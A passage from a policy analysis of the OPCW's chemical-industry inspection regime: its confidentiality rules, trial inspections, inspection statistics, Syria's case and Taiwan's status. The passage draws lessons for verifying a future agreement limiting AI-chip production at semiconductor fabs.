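A fab's yield would presumably belong in the highest class, along with other specific data about how a process runs.

The OPCW's *Section M* (2008), part of its guidance on declarations, acknowledges a state's right to choose the classification of the information it supplies. The Secretariat cannot lower that classification without the state's written consent. If a state reveals something sensitive during an inspection without classifying it, the inspectors must treat it as Highly Protected. A classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a time limit.

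Secretariat staff, whatever their rank, may see a confidential file only if they need it for their work. Access to Highly Protected material also requires written authorisation in each case. The Secretariat records who opens a file and when. Copying a Highly Protected document normally requires a senior colleague's consent, and each copy is numbered. As far as possible, files identify a plant by a code instead of its name. The Secretariat must give a country 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to confidential information about that country.

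Classified information can still reach other governments. The Confidentiality Annex requires the OPCW to routinely give member states the data they need to be sure that others are complying, including declarations. For Schedule 2 sites, the Verification Annex lists what states can obtain on request: a site's name, owner, address and main activities, and which declared chemicals it handles. The list leaves out quantities and production capacity, which are probably what a competitor would most like to know.

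An agreement on chips would need an equally clear rule about which data governments receive and which only the inspectorate sees, but that rule would be harder to write. If governments received exact output for each fab, they could learn a good deal about the business of TSMC and its customers. If only the inspectorate received it, each government would have to trust the inspectorate's word that rival countries were keeping to the production limit. Governments can more easily accept vague figures about each other's chemical factories, because the chemical treaty does not cap how much phosgene or acetone a country may produce.

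### Who may inspect, and what they owe afterwards

States have some say over who inspects their factories. When the Secretariat proposes new inspectors, each state has 30 days to bar any of them from working on its territory, without giving a reason. A state can also object later to an inspector it has accepted, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. If there are so many objections that the Secretariat cannot do its work, the Director-General refers the matter to the Executive Council.

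A government can object to an inspector for commercial reasons. Under the US statute in OpenJurist's *Title 22*, the President can object, among other grounds, because an inspector would pose a risk to the "economic well-being of the United States", and no court may review the objection. A similar rule for fabs could let a government exclude anyone who had worked for a foreign chipmaker. But few people outside the industry understand a leading-edge fab, so if every government did this, the inspectorate might have trouble finding qualified staff.

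Inspectors must keep what they learn confidential even after they leave the OPCW, and the treaty's Confidentiality Annex sets no end date for this duty. They also sign individual secrecy agreements, but the standard agreement expires five years after their employment ends (OPCW 2015).

Five years of secrecy is a long time at the leading edge of chipmaking, where TSMC has introduced a new generation of its process every two or three years. It protects less if the firm likely to benefit from a leak is several generations behind, since old recipes could still save that firm years of work. The Confidentiality Annex also does not stop a former inspector from joining a competitor. An agreement on fabs would need longer secrecy contracts and probably a waiting period before inspectors could return to the industry.

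Challenge inspections carry an additional risk because the accusing state's observer may see confidential information. The policy makes the accusing state responsible for ensuring that the observer keeps this information confidential, and requires it to have penalties for a breach. The accused state can avoid the risk by refusing the observer, and a government with a fab to protect would probably do so.

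### What a firm can do after a leak

Only states can bring a case before the OPCW, so a firm that believes an inspector has leaked its secrets has to persuade its own government to complain. The Director-General must investigate if a government complains or if there are sufficient signs of a violation. Any unauthorised disclosure counts as a breach, even an accidental one that does no damage. If the investigation takes more than three months, the Director-General should send the parties a progress report.

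Current OPCW staff who leak secrets face discipline under the organisation's staff rules. Former staff who do so may receive a written censure, be banned from working for the OPCW again or lose financial benefits. These penalties might not deter an engineer with a large salary offer from a rival chipmaker.

A court could impose a more serious penalty, but inspectors remain immune for their official acts even after they leave the country they inspected. The Director-General can waive this immunity, but the policy allows a waiver only for a serious breach, when the investigation has established who was responsible and the leak has caused damage. A member state with jurisdiction must then be willing to prosecute. If the suspect lives in a country outside the treaty, the Director-General can do little more than ask its government to help, and even that requires approval from the member states.

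A government dissatisfied with the Director-General's investigation can take the dispute to the Confidentiality Commission. The Commission has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups, who serve in a personal capacity. They first try to mediate. If that fails, they write a report with nonbinding recommendations. The Commission can make a binding decision only in a dispute between two states that have both agreed to one, so a government cannot obtain a binding award against the OPCW. Firms cannot bring cases to the Commission.

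The firm cannot expect money from the OPCW either. The Confidentiality Annex states that the organisation "shall not be held liable" for breaches by members of the Secretariat. Negotiators had an obvious reason for this rule: its members fund the OPCW, and one large judgment could have disrupted its budget. But the rule leaves the firm to bear the cost of a leak. The policy mentions compensation only as something that individual states might provide.

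The firm's remedies therefore depend on national law. It could sue a competitor that used the stolen information, if it could prove where the information came from. In the United States, it could also sue the government under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which allows claims for harm that OPCW inspectors cause. The government can then try to recover the money from those responsible. A chipmaker would have good reason to demand a similar right, though the sums could be far larger. The hardest part of such a claim would be proving how much a leaked process was worth to a rival that might have developed it anyway.

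### What states added at home

Most of the protection a firm experiences comes from its own government. The UK government lists safeguarding confidential company information among its escorts' main objectives, and the escorts also advise firms on managed access during the visit. India gave its National Authority the same responsibility, according to the official explanation of its implementing law, available on Indian Kanoon. These arrangements help firms use rights the treaty already gives them.

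The United States added its own limits, including some on samples. The US Code lets a plant's owner or operator decide whether plant staff or the inspectors take a sample, and it forbids sending samples collected in an American inspection to a laboratory abroad. Under the treaty itself, inspectors are to send samples to OPCW-designated laboratories whenever they consider it necessary. American laboratories have held this designation, so samples can still be analyzed away from the plant, but other states have to accept results from laboratories in the inspected country.

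The warrant rules apply when a firm refuses entry. According to CustomsMobile's *§ 6725. Warrants*, a judge "shall promptly issue" an administrative warrant for a routine inspection if the government swears to a short list of facts, such as that the treaty is in force for the United States. The judge does not need evidence that the firm has done anything wrong.

The legal requirement is much stricter for a challenge inspection. If the firm withholds consent, the same section of the code requires the government to obtain a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The accusing country's evidence would probably have to persuade an American judge, and some of it might come from intelligence sources that the country does not want to reveal. The government would have to obtain the warrant before the treaty's deadline for access, 108 hours after the inspectors land.

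The broadest exemption comes from the 1998 act, which lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The treaty gives states no such power. They can protect national security through managed access, but only the Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection. An American refusal would therefore appear to break the treaty, even if it were legal under US law.

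Critics of these exemptions worry most that other countries will copy them. The United States can hardly object if another country keeps its samples at home or lets its president turn inspectors away. If every member banned the export of samples, inspectors in a country without a designated laboratory could not send samples for outside analysis. A right to refuse inspections is worse, because a government that was hiding something would be the most likely to use it and could cite American law in its defense. The exemptions would then protect American secrets but make inspections elsewhere less reliable, including those the United States had requested.

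Defenders reply that the Senate would not have approved the treaty without concessions. The treaty passed by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, only seven votes more than the required two-thirds majority. The Senate made its consent conditional on the ban on exporting samples and the warrant rules. If the Senate had voted no, the treaty would have entered into force without the United States, which had the world's second-largest declared stockpile of chemical weapons. American membership was arguably worth some loss of rigour.

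This reply is strongest for the warrants, because the US Constitution restricts searches of private property and the treaty explicitly allows for such limits. The reply also works for the ban on samples, though that ban was a political choice. It is much weaker for the President's power to refuse inspections. Congress added that power in the 1998 act, more than a year after the United States joined the treaty, so it was not a condition of ratification. The power may still have helped win votes for the act, which Congress had to pass before inspections of American industry could begin.

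Negotiators of a chip agreement should expect similar demands, especially for fabs that make both military and commercial chips. If the United States won the right to refuse inspections at the fabs of Intel, its largest domestic maker of advanced processors, China could claim the same right for SMIC, its leading foundry.

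## Trial inspections before the treaty

Governments tested many of these rules at working chemical plants before they signed the treaty in 1993. Negotiators drafted it at the Conference on Disarmament, a forum of about 40 states in Geneva. In the summer of 1988 the forum's committee on chemical weapons proposed that interested countries hold "national trial inspections". Each government would choose a plant at home, appoint its own experts as inspectors and see whether they could check the plant under the current draft.

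*Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (Lewis, 1989) reported that six countries had held a trial inspection by March 1989: the United States, Sweden, Hungary, Italy, the Soviet Union and Brazil. Up to 15 more planned to do so within weeks. The Conference on Disarmament's list of papers (1990) includes trials in Egypt, India, Yugoslavia, Austria and Canada. In *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons*, written for the US arms control agency, Ross, Sams and Wright (1991) analysed more than 40 trials held by June 1991, some at chemical plants and others at military sites.

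### A German plant with thirty other products

West Germany held its trial on 9 February 1989, and the Conference on Disarmament (1989) published the government's report. The plant stood inside a large chemical complex and made a Schedule 2 chemical used in medicines, pigments and resins. It produced only about 100 tonnes a year, in short runs that took a few weeks in total. For the rest of the year the same equipment made about 30 other products, and staff could switch between them within a week. Inspectors would face much the same problem at a fab that makes phone processors and AI chips on the same machines.

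Government experts acted as the international inspectorate. They sent the firm a questionnaire and visited on 24 January to agree on the boundaries of the inspection, the sampling points and the handling of secrets. The inspectorate could keep general information about the plant, but plans and production figures would stay locked up on site. The firm would not show anyone the temperature, pressure, additives or duration of the reaction.

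Five inspectors chose on the day where to take samples and which storage tank to measure, then watched the analyses in three laboratories. They also mixed the samples together and tested the mixture for phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur, chlorine and aromatic compounds, none of which should have been in any sample, according to the managers. A positive result would have been suspicious because nerve agents contain phosphorus and mustard gas contains sulphur and chlorine. The result was negative, and the inspectors learned almost nothing from it about the firm's process.

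The inspectors then checked the records, comparing purchases of a raw material with output and sales by using conversion factors from the scientific literature. Staff had covered the names of suppliers and customers, as well as the process settings in the plant's logbook. The figures matched the declaration within the margin of error.

The inspectors also checked the yield of individual batches. The firm let them see how much product each batch gave but not the settings used, and the figures stayed at the plant. A chipmaker might accept the same compromise, but a false yield would be harder to spot in a fab. The German inspectors could look up roughly how much product to expect from a tonne of raw material, whereas no reference book gives the yield of a new chip on a new process.

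The German officials acknowledged that inspectors had trouble following the chemical's path, because a multi-purpose plant can send its product through different pipes and tanks. They also acknowledged that other plants in the complex could have made the same chemical. They concluded that checking quantities beyond the inspected unit would give better evidence than a technical inspection of the unit alone. They thought a large firm could hardly falsify so many interlocking records, but did not extend this conclusion to small firms. The trial did not test this judgement, because nobody at the plant tried to falsify anything.

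### A planted diversion in France

The French trial, in March 1989, included some deliberate cheating. The plant made a product that the organisers treated as a Schedule 2 chemical for the exercise. The plant diverted a small amount of an intermediate, a chemical made on the way to the final product, and the three inspectors found the discrepancy. The plant's representative explained it as an undeclared sale to meet market demand.

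Accounting probably helped the inspectors most. They had 14 months of figures on stocks and movements, and the standard consumption of materials at each stage of production. They also needed monthly returns from several years to check averages. Sampling helped little, because the laboratory meant to analyse the samples was too busy to do so in time. The team took air samples instead, but the results arrived after the inspection was over.

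To protect its information, the firm let inspectors take notes only in notebooks with numbered pages, which the plant collected every evening, and a plant representative checked any communication with the outside world. The firm let inspectors see in its accounts which countries had received the product, but hid prices, suppliers and customers. West German firms had also been reluctant to identify their customers, and the government's report ranked this information with technical know-how among the firms' most sensitive secrets. A foundry would presumably be reluctant too, since its order book shows how many chips each customer plans to sell.

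The inspection took two days, but the whole exercise took seven, including the initial visits, the negotiations and the final evaluation. The plant lost no production, but its supervisors spent the equivalent of three months of a manager's work preparing for the inspection and helping to carry it out. The French report recommended a team of four, including one specialist in organisation and accounting.

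### Practice challenge inspections

Governments also practised challenge inspections, which a state would be able to demand if it suspected another of a violation. Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to the British delegation, wrote in *Inspections on Request* that these were originally conceived as "rather dramatic measures of last resort". The inspections worried military planners because the suspected site might be an ammunition depot or an air base with secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

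The Conference on Disarmament's list for 1990 contains ten reports on trial inspections, from countries on both sides of the Cold War. Czechoslovakia held one at a chemical plant and another at a military site. In 1991, Poland told the Conference about a trial at Soviet military facilities on Polish territory.

Britain held four trial inspections at military sites, where it tested letting inspectors choose at random which parts of a site to see. British officials concluded that inspectors could effectively check even a store of nuclear weapons without learning its secrets (Greco 1991, *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*). East Germany proposed instead that inspectors begin with the least intrusive checks and go further only if the results left doubts. The United States tested this approach in two trials.

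The British result is encouraging for fabs, since few commercial sites are as sensitive as a nuclear weapons store. But British officials were judging whether their own procedures had protected their secrets, and no foreign team was there to try to discover them. The method also could not hide a total, such as a fab's output.

### Why chemical firms helped to write the rules

Part of the American chemical industry lobbied against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress. Public outcry over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange during the Vietnam War later persuaded manufacturers that military work could ruin their image. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 180 members owned more than 90 percent of American capacity,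 began supporting negotiations for a global ban in 1978.

Greco says Western associations turned to cooperation later, after chemical attacks in the Iran-Iraq war and better US-Soviet relations had revived the negotiations. The two accounts are compatible, because American firms already feared for their reputation and the war made it more damaging for any chemical firm to be seen obstructing a ban.

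Firms also feared that diplomats would write bad rules without them. The American association chose to help shape the treaty rather than be presented with a finished text. In September 1989, diplomats met representatives of about 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity at a conference in Canberra. The conference led to an industry forum that met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva and won several of the treaty's limits on intrusive inspections and its protections for business secrets. Will Carpenter, who chaired the American association's working group on the treaty, said industry had managed to "bring the diplomats to reality".

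In June 1991 the industry associations asked for broader inspections than the draft treaty provided, proposing random inspections of every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their precursors. The draft covered mainly producers of dual-use chemicals, most of them in Western countries, so including more plants would spread the burden more evenly. It would also make it harder for a government to hide a weapons programme in an ordinary factory. Negotiators adopted a narrower version after the United States became concerned about exposing sensitive military facilities and some developing countries objected on behalf of their young chemical industries.

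Chipmakers would have some of the same motives. If they expected governments to agree on inspections anyway, they would want a say in the procedures, and they might prefer rules that also applied to their rivals. But American chemical firms no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban cost them no sales. A cap on AI chip production would restrict one of the chip industry's most valuable products, and firms might well use their role in the negotiations to oppose the cap itself.

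### The engineer who played the spy

Even firms that supported the treaty worried that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. The Office of Technology Assessment examined how this could happen. A container label might identify a supplier, an instrument panel might show the temperature of a reaction, and residue in a valve might reveal another product made with the same equipment. The Office thought production records arguably posed the greatest risk. Small firms whose business depended on a single specialised process had the most to lose.

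The third American trial tested whether an inspection could expose trade secrets. Monsanto, an agricultural chemicals company, placed one of its engineers on the team that inspected its plant in Luling, Louisiana. He did not know how the plant operated, and his task was to collect as many useful secrets as he could. By looking around and studying the records, he worked out enough about the process to save a competitor significant development time and money.

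The Office cautioned that this might be a worst case. The engineer spent two and a half days on his assignment, had no inspection duties and was less closely supervised than his colleagues. As a Monsanto employee, he may also have recognised company habits that would have meant little to an outsider. But an industrial-security expert told the Office that a real spy would arrive with extensive knowledge of the plant and a list of questions. It is therefore unclear whether the trial overstated the risk, but it showed that a skilled visitor can learn valuable things without stealing a document.

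The Office nevertheless judged that inspections might increase the threat of espionage only marginally. A company that wanted a rival's process would have to get its spy onto the right inspection team, and it could more easily bribe or hire one of the rival's employees. A 1992 survey offers some support for this view, since current or former employees were involved in 37 percent of the incidents that chemical firms reported. But only 11 chemical firms took part, and victims of espionage were probably more likely to reply.

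The study's main practical finding was that firms could manage the risk by preparing. They could decide exactly what about a machine was secret (its size, its shape or the fact that they had it) and protect only that. The Office warned against spending too much, since a piece of tape over a gauge might work as well as an expensive screen. It also suggested keeping records of treaty-controlled chemicals separate from the rest, so that an audit would expose less. But it noted that inspectors might insist on seeing everything to check that the separate records were accurate. Fab inspectors would have good reason to insist, because a separate ledger for declared AI chips would not include AI chips that the fab had recorded as something else.

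These recommendations are sensible, but they rest more on reasoning than measurement. To find out how much preparation helps, someone would have to compare what a spy learns at prepared and unprepared plants.

### How to run a trial at a fab

The trials were useful practice but weak tests of how a real inspection would go. Akzo, the Dutch-owned company that hosted the first American trial, had volunteered, which a firm with something to hide presumably would not have done. Ross and colleagues note that the inspectors were all citizens of the country holding the trial, so nobody had to work through an interpreter or face a team from a hostile state. The German and French teams had also made detailed arrangements with the plants in advance, while a real team might arrive with 48 hours' notice.

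The trials did not settle how much work an inspection required. Ross and colleagues found that recent cost estimates for the same Schedule 2 plant ranged from three inspectors for three days (9 inspector-days) to ten inspectors for five days (50 inspector-days).

The bigger weakness is that most trials apparently gave inspectors no violation to find. A clean result at a compliant plant shows that the procedure is workable, but not that inspectors would detect a violation. The French success is only one case. If inspectors detect the violation in all *n* comparable trials, the lowest detection rate *p* consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence satisfies *pⁿ* = 0.05. That rate is just 5 percent after one success in one trial, and about 74 percent after ten in ten.

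Trial inspections of fabs should include planted discrepancies of different sizes. For example, fab managers might leave 100 wafers of AI chips out of the accounts, or record them as phone processors. At 60 chips per wafer and a yield of 65 percent, that would conceal about 3,900 working chips. Some trials should contain no discrepancy, to show how often inspectors raise a false alarm, and the inspectors should not know which trials those are. Because a wafer takes months to finish, inspectors would also need records covering a full production cycle, or a second visit.

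To measure what a trial inspection leaks, the organisers could add an engineer from a rival chipmaker to the team. Before the visit, the engineer would list the questions the rival most wanted answered and write down its current answers, including anything it had learned by taking the fab's chips apart. The engineer would answer the same questions again after the visit, and the host would mark both sets of answers. The difference would show what the inspection had revealed. The organisers could repeat the exercise with another engineer after the fab had covered its screens and edited its records, to measure how much this preparation helped.

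No chipmaker would willingly let a rival's engineer study its newest process. It might accept a retired engineer under a strict secrecy contract, or the trial could take place at a fab running a process several generations old. The older fab would be easier to arrange, but the trial would probably overstate how well inspectors can detect cheating. Its yields would have stabilized years ago, so a false figure would stand out, whereas yields on a new process can change from month to month, making missing chips easier to hide.

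## What the inspections since 1997 show

By the end of August 2025, after nearly three decades under these rules, the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries. No publicly known routine inspection has caught a firm diverting chemicals from a declared plant to weapons. Either the chemical industry almost always obeys the treaty, or inspectors would rarely notice violations. The published figures are much less useful for judging how likely inspectors are to detect violations than for judging how often they visit.

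### How often inspectors visit

In its annual report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) lists 241 industry inspections for every year from 2015 to 2019. The pandemic cut the number to 82 in 2020, and by 2024 it had recovered only to 200. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 inspections in 39 countries for 2025. The plan was for 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, which would return the number to its 2019 level.

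The Director-General warned in the same March 2026 speech that worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in some countries might keep inspectors from meeting the 2026 target. They had completed 45 visits by then, roughly on schedule.

The table compares the 2025 inspections with the number of sites open to inspection at the end of 2024.

| | Inspectable sites | Inspections in 2025 | Average interval between visits | Average chance of a visit in a year |
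|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 49 | 4.7 years | 21% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years | 2.7% |
| OCPF | 4,441 | 130 | 34 years | 2.9% |
| All | 5,072 | 200 | 25 years | 3.9% |

In 28 years the OPCW has carried out fewer inspections than there are sites now open to inspection. Inspectors have returned to many Schedule 2 plants several times, so many OCPFs must never have been inspected.

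The inspectorate is small. It has at least 53 inspectors, the number who took at least one training course between October 2025 and March 2026. Industry inspections used 2,223 inspector-days in 2024, or about 11 per inspection. Schedule 2 inspections averaged 18 and OCPF inspections just over eight. These counts presumably include travel and preparation, since two to four people spending at most 24 hours at an OCPF would not use eight inspector-days. To save on travel, teams often go straight from one site to another. They made 54 such trips in 2024, 12 of them across a border.

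The OPCW (2025) approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification. The verification budget also covers work on actual chemical weapons, which took 37 percent of inspector-days in 2024. If costs are proportional to inspector-days, about €21 million is left for industry, or roughly €100,000 for each of the 210 planned inspections.

A fab inspection would take longer than a chemical plant inspection and need more specialised staff. But even at ten times the price, yearly visits to 50 fabs and packaging plants would cost €50 million, less than one extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine. A chip inspectorate could visit every important site each year if governments were willing to pay.

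### What inspectors find

None of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 ended in an "uncertainty", the most serious grade. Eleven, or 5.5 percent, produced an "issue requiring further attention", so at most 11 can have turned up an undeclared plant. In 108 cases, more than half, the inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declaration. Three teams travelled to OCPFs that were not subject to inspection and were on the list only because of errors in the declarations.

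Declarations therefore seem to be often incomplete but rarely badly wrong. Most of these errors are mistakes that nobody tried to hide, though, and an inspector who spots an outdated product code could still miss a forged batch record. Frequent honest mistakes also give cheats an excuse. If half of all fab declarations needed correcting, a manager with 100 unexplained wafers could plausibly blame a clerical error.

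Inspectors rarely take and analyse samples, which is their most direct test. They did so at 11 industrial sites in 2015, at none in 2021 or 2022, and at six in 2024. From 2015 to 2024, sampling took place in 55 of 1,923 inspections, or about 3 percent. In the rest, inspectors relied on observation, interviews with staff and records. This makes the OPCW's experience somewhat more relevant to fabs, where a chemical sample would be of little use. It also means that a finding of "no Schedule 1 chemicals found" is usually based on the absence of suspicious equipment and paperwork.

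Many governments also declare late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) counts 72 states that met the deadline of 31 March 2026, compared with 76 a year earlier. For 2024, 21 states with something to declare missed the deadline. Belgium filed one day late and Kuwait almost a year late. Of the treaty's 193 members, 101 eventually filed for 2024. Most of the others presumably had no relevant industry, but the OPCW cannot easily distinguish a country with nothing to declare from one that has not checked.

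Lateness would probably be a smaller problem for chips, because few countries matter to chip production. China, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States all met the 2026 deadline.

#### Shipments that do not match

The OPCW can also check declarations without visiting a site, by comparing what one country says it exported with what another says it imported. For 2023, states reported 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals between members. Of these, 807 were large enough to require declaration, and 567 of those (70 percent) showed discrepancies.

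Discrepancies between two countries' figures can arise even when no chemicals have gone missing. One country might count a shipment in December that the other counts in January, or the two might treat mixtures differently. But the OPCW cannot closely investigate every discrepancy, so it could easily miss a real diversion among hundreds with innocent explanations.

The figures for Schedule 1 chemicals are much better. States declared 29 transfers for 2023, and for 28 of them both the sending and receiving states had notified the OPCW and declared the transfer. There are few such transfers, and both governments normally have to notify the OPCW before each one, so they have to agree on the details first.

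An agreement on chips should copy the Schedule 1 procedure. The most useful comparison would be between wafers leaving a fab and wafers arriving at a packaging plant, often in another country. If each plant reported only a yearly total, calculated in its own way, the totals might match no better than those for phosgene. Notices for each shipment, with the same lot numbers at both ends, would leave fewer innocent mismatches. There would be far more than 29 shipments, but chipmakers already track wafers by lot.

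### The odds of reaching one bad plant

Suppose that one of the 4,441 inspectable OCPFs starts making a nerve-agent precursor in secret. With 130 inspections a year, the chance that inspectors visit it in any given year is

*p* = 130 / 4,441 ≈ 2.9%

If a site's chance of a visit in any one year is *p*, its chance of at least one visit in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. That is about 26 percent over ten years, and it reaches 50 percent after about 23 years. This assumes that every site is equally likely to be chosen each year. In practice some sites are more likely to be chosen than others, and the limit on inspections per country lowers the odds in countries with many plants.

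Inspectors who visit a plant that is breaking the rules may also miss the violation. If they had a 50 percent chance of noticing it, the yearly chance of catching it would fall to about 1.5 percent, and the chance over ten years to about 14 percent. A weapons programme could finish its work well within ten years.

If inspectors visited every declared fab each year, *p* would be 100 percent, and success would depend on whether they noticed the missing wafers. The chemical inspections provide the least evidence on that part of the problem.

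### Why a clean record proves little

The number of violations that inspectors should expect to find is

*expected findings = N × v × d*

where *N* is the number of inspections, *v* is the share of inspected sites that are breaking the rules, and *d* is the chance that an inspection detects a violation. A record of no findings limits *v* and *d* only when they are multiplied together. With 4,891 inspections and no diversion found, the product of the two is at most about 0.06 percent, at 95 percent confidence. How reassuring that is depends entirely on how good the inspectors are.

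| If an inspection detects a violation with a chance of | The share of violating sites could be as high as | Out of 5,072 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.06% | 3 |
| 10% | 0.6% | 31 |
| 1% | 6% | 311 |

Even these limits are somewhat too strict, because they depend on the inspected sites being a fair sample of all sites, and inspectors repeatedly returned to the same Schedule 2 plants.

The record rules out widespread cheating that inspectors would usually catch. If 1 percent of sites had been making weapons and inspectors had caught nine in ten of them, the 4,891 inspections would have produced about 44 findings. But if one site in a thousand had been cheating and inspectors had a 10 percent chance of noticing, there would have been a 61 percent chance of finding nothing, compared with 100 percent if every site had complied. The clean record is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely under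 full compliance as under this small amount of well-hidden cheating, which makes it very weak evidence for either.

The lack of findings may mean that the prospect of inspection deters firms from breaking the rules, which would be the system's main achievement. It may also mean that the few governments that want chemical weapons make them at sites that are not on the list. The statistics would be the same in either case, so telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the inspection system, such as a defector, a captured archive or a change of government. Syria has provided all three to some degree.

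### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, during its civil war, and declared a stockpile of chemical weapons. International teams removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tons of chemicals, and in January 2016 the OPCW confirmed that everything Syria had declared had been destroyed. Koblentz (2026) points out in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons afterward. The OPCW could not ensure that Syria's declaration was complete, even though it could verify the destruction of the chemicals Syria declared.

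From 2014 a special OPCW team compared Syria's declaration with documents, interviews and samples, and asked the government to explain the gaps. Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development facilities, six chemical warfare agents and a substantial quantity of munitions. So persistent questioning exposed some omissions, but 19 of the 26 issues the team raised were still unresolved in March 2026.

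Wide access did not settle the matter either. The OPCW's Executive Council gave inspectors the right to enter every building and room at two sites of Syria's military research centre twice a year, which is far more access than routine inspections of chemical plants allow. In November 2018 the inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of the sites. By their eleventh round of visits, six years later, Syria still had not explained the finding well enough for them to close the case. A sample can raise a suspicion, but the inspected government usually holds the records needed to resolve it.

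The Assad government fell in December 2024, and its successors invited the OPCW in. Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction* reports that Syria had declared 26 sites, while more than 100 others may have played a part in the programme. If all of them did, the old government had declared about one site in five, and even perfect inspections of the declared sites would have missed the rest.

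By March 2026 the OPCW had visited 20 locations in Syria since the change of government. A sample from one contained a chemical warfare agent, and samples from another contained signs of nerve agents. The new authorities handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents. The OPCW interviewed former members of the weapons programme, and some told it about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo.

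The OPCW learned of the cylinders in August 2025 and asked the Syrian authorities to leave them where they were. Poor security delayed the visit until 27 January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The team found parts at the scrapyard that might have come from the cylinders. The cylinders were removed even though the government was cooperating and the inspectors already knew about the site.

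A leading-edge fab would be much harder to hide than a chemical workshop. It needs huge amounts of power, many engineers, and lithography machines from a single supplier that knows where it delivered them. The Syrian experience is more worrying for smaller chip facilities, such as a packaging line in an ordinary industrial building, and for finished chips, which are easier to move than gas cylinders. If inspectors learned of an undeclared store of AI chips, they would need to seal or watch it within days.

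### Why no state has demanded a challenge inspection

The treaty provides for challenge inspections to deal with undeclared sites, but no state has ever used them. Fear of losing a vote cannot be the main reason, because a request goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to block it.

There have been plenty of accusations. In February 2026, five European governments told the OPCW they had concluded that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. They sent a letter and a joint statement but did not ask to inspect anything in Russia. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using chemicals in their war, and each has asked the OPCW for technical assistance, a procedure in which a state seeks help with its own case. In Sudan's civil war, the countries in dispute over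 alleged chemical attacks have used the treaty's consultation procedure. The Director-General noted that the Secretariat has no authority to act on its own initiative in such cases.

This is partly because a challenge inspection needs a place to inspect, and many of these accusations concern an attack rather than a factory. Investigators can find traces of a poison in a victim's body without knowing which laboratory made it. For Syria, member states gave the OPCW separate mandates to establish whether attacks had taken place and who was responsible.

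The accuser would also take a considerable risk. It might expose its intelligence sources. An undeclared site can have five days to prepare, which is long enough to empty a small laboratory. If the team found nothing, the accused country would announce that the OPCW had cleared it, even if it had removed the evidence. The accused might also demand an inspection of a sensitive site in the accuser's country.

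A government that trusts its own intelligence can impose sanctions or publish its accusations without waiting for inspectors. Each year without a challenge inspection also makes the first one a bigger political event. The negotiators wanted a tool that states would use in a crisis, but they may have made it so accusatory that states won't use it even then.

The possibility of a challenge inspection did not deter Assad's government from cheating. It may have deterred cheating in 1997, but it is harder to believe that it still does after almost 30 years without one, because a threat loses force when nobody expects anyone to carry it out.

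A chip agreement could avoid some of this by separating short-notice inspections from accusations. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces until 2026, let each side carry out up to 18 inspections a year without alleging any violation. If China and the United States each had a yearly quota of visits to undeclared buildings near the other's fabs, each visit would be routine. Governments would resist opening undeclared buildings to a rival, so the quota would have to be small, but even two visits a year would be more useful than a stronger inspection right that states never use.

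### Taiwan and the nuclear precedent

OPCW inspectors do not visit Taiwan's large chemical industry, because Taiwan cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its government lost China's seat at the UN in 1971, and the treaty's depositary is the UN Secretary-General. The UN system does not treat Taiwan as a separate state, so the OPCW does not count it among the four states outside the treaty. The treaty bans members from trading Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, which gives most outsiders a reason to join but cannot bring Taiwan in.

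Taiwan is not a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the OPCW does not inspect its chemical plants. This is a modest gap for chemicals. A chip agreement that copied the OPCW's membership rules would have a much more serious one, because it would leave out TSMC's most advanced fabs, which are in Taiwan and are the most important chip plants in the world.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons, has dealt with the same problem. It inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites mainly under a 1971 agreement between the agency, the government in Taipei and the United States. Within days, the IAEA's board recognised Beijing as the representative of China and Taiwan lost its membership, but the inspections continued. The agency lists the island as "Taiwan, China" and treats its dealings with the authorities there as non-governmental,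 so it does not have to take a position on whether Taiwan is a state. Taiwan later accepted the agency's stricter modern inspection rules.

The arrangement has depended heavily on the United States, which supplied Taiwan with reactors and fuel and could insist on inspections in return. In 1988 the United States also pressured Taiwan into shutting down a secret nuclear weapons effort that inspections alone had not stopped, after a senior Taiwanese scientist defected with evidence of it.

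A similar three-way agreement could let inspectors into Taiwanese fabs. The United States and its allies would again have leverage, because TSMC depends on American chip-design software and Dutch lithography machines. China has tolerated nuclear inspections in Taiwan, presumably because it doesn't want Taiwan to have a nuclear bomb. But an agreement on AI chips would limit China itself, and China would want proof that TSMC was not producing extra chips for the United States. Taiwan would hardly want to send China detailed figures on its most valuable industry. The nuclear precedent solves the problem of Taiwan's legal status fairly well, but it is much less useful for deciding who would see the data.

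### The unpaid budget of 2026

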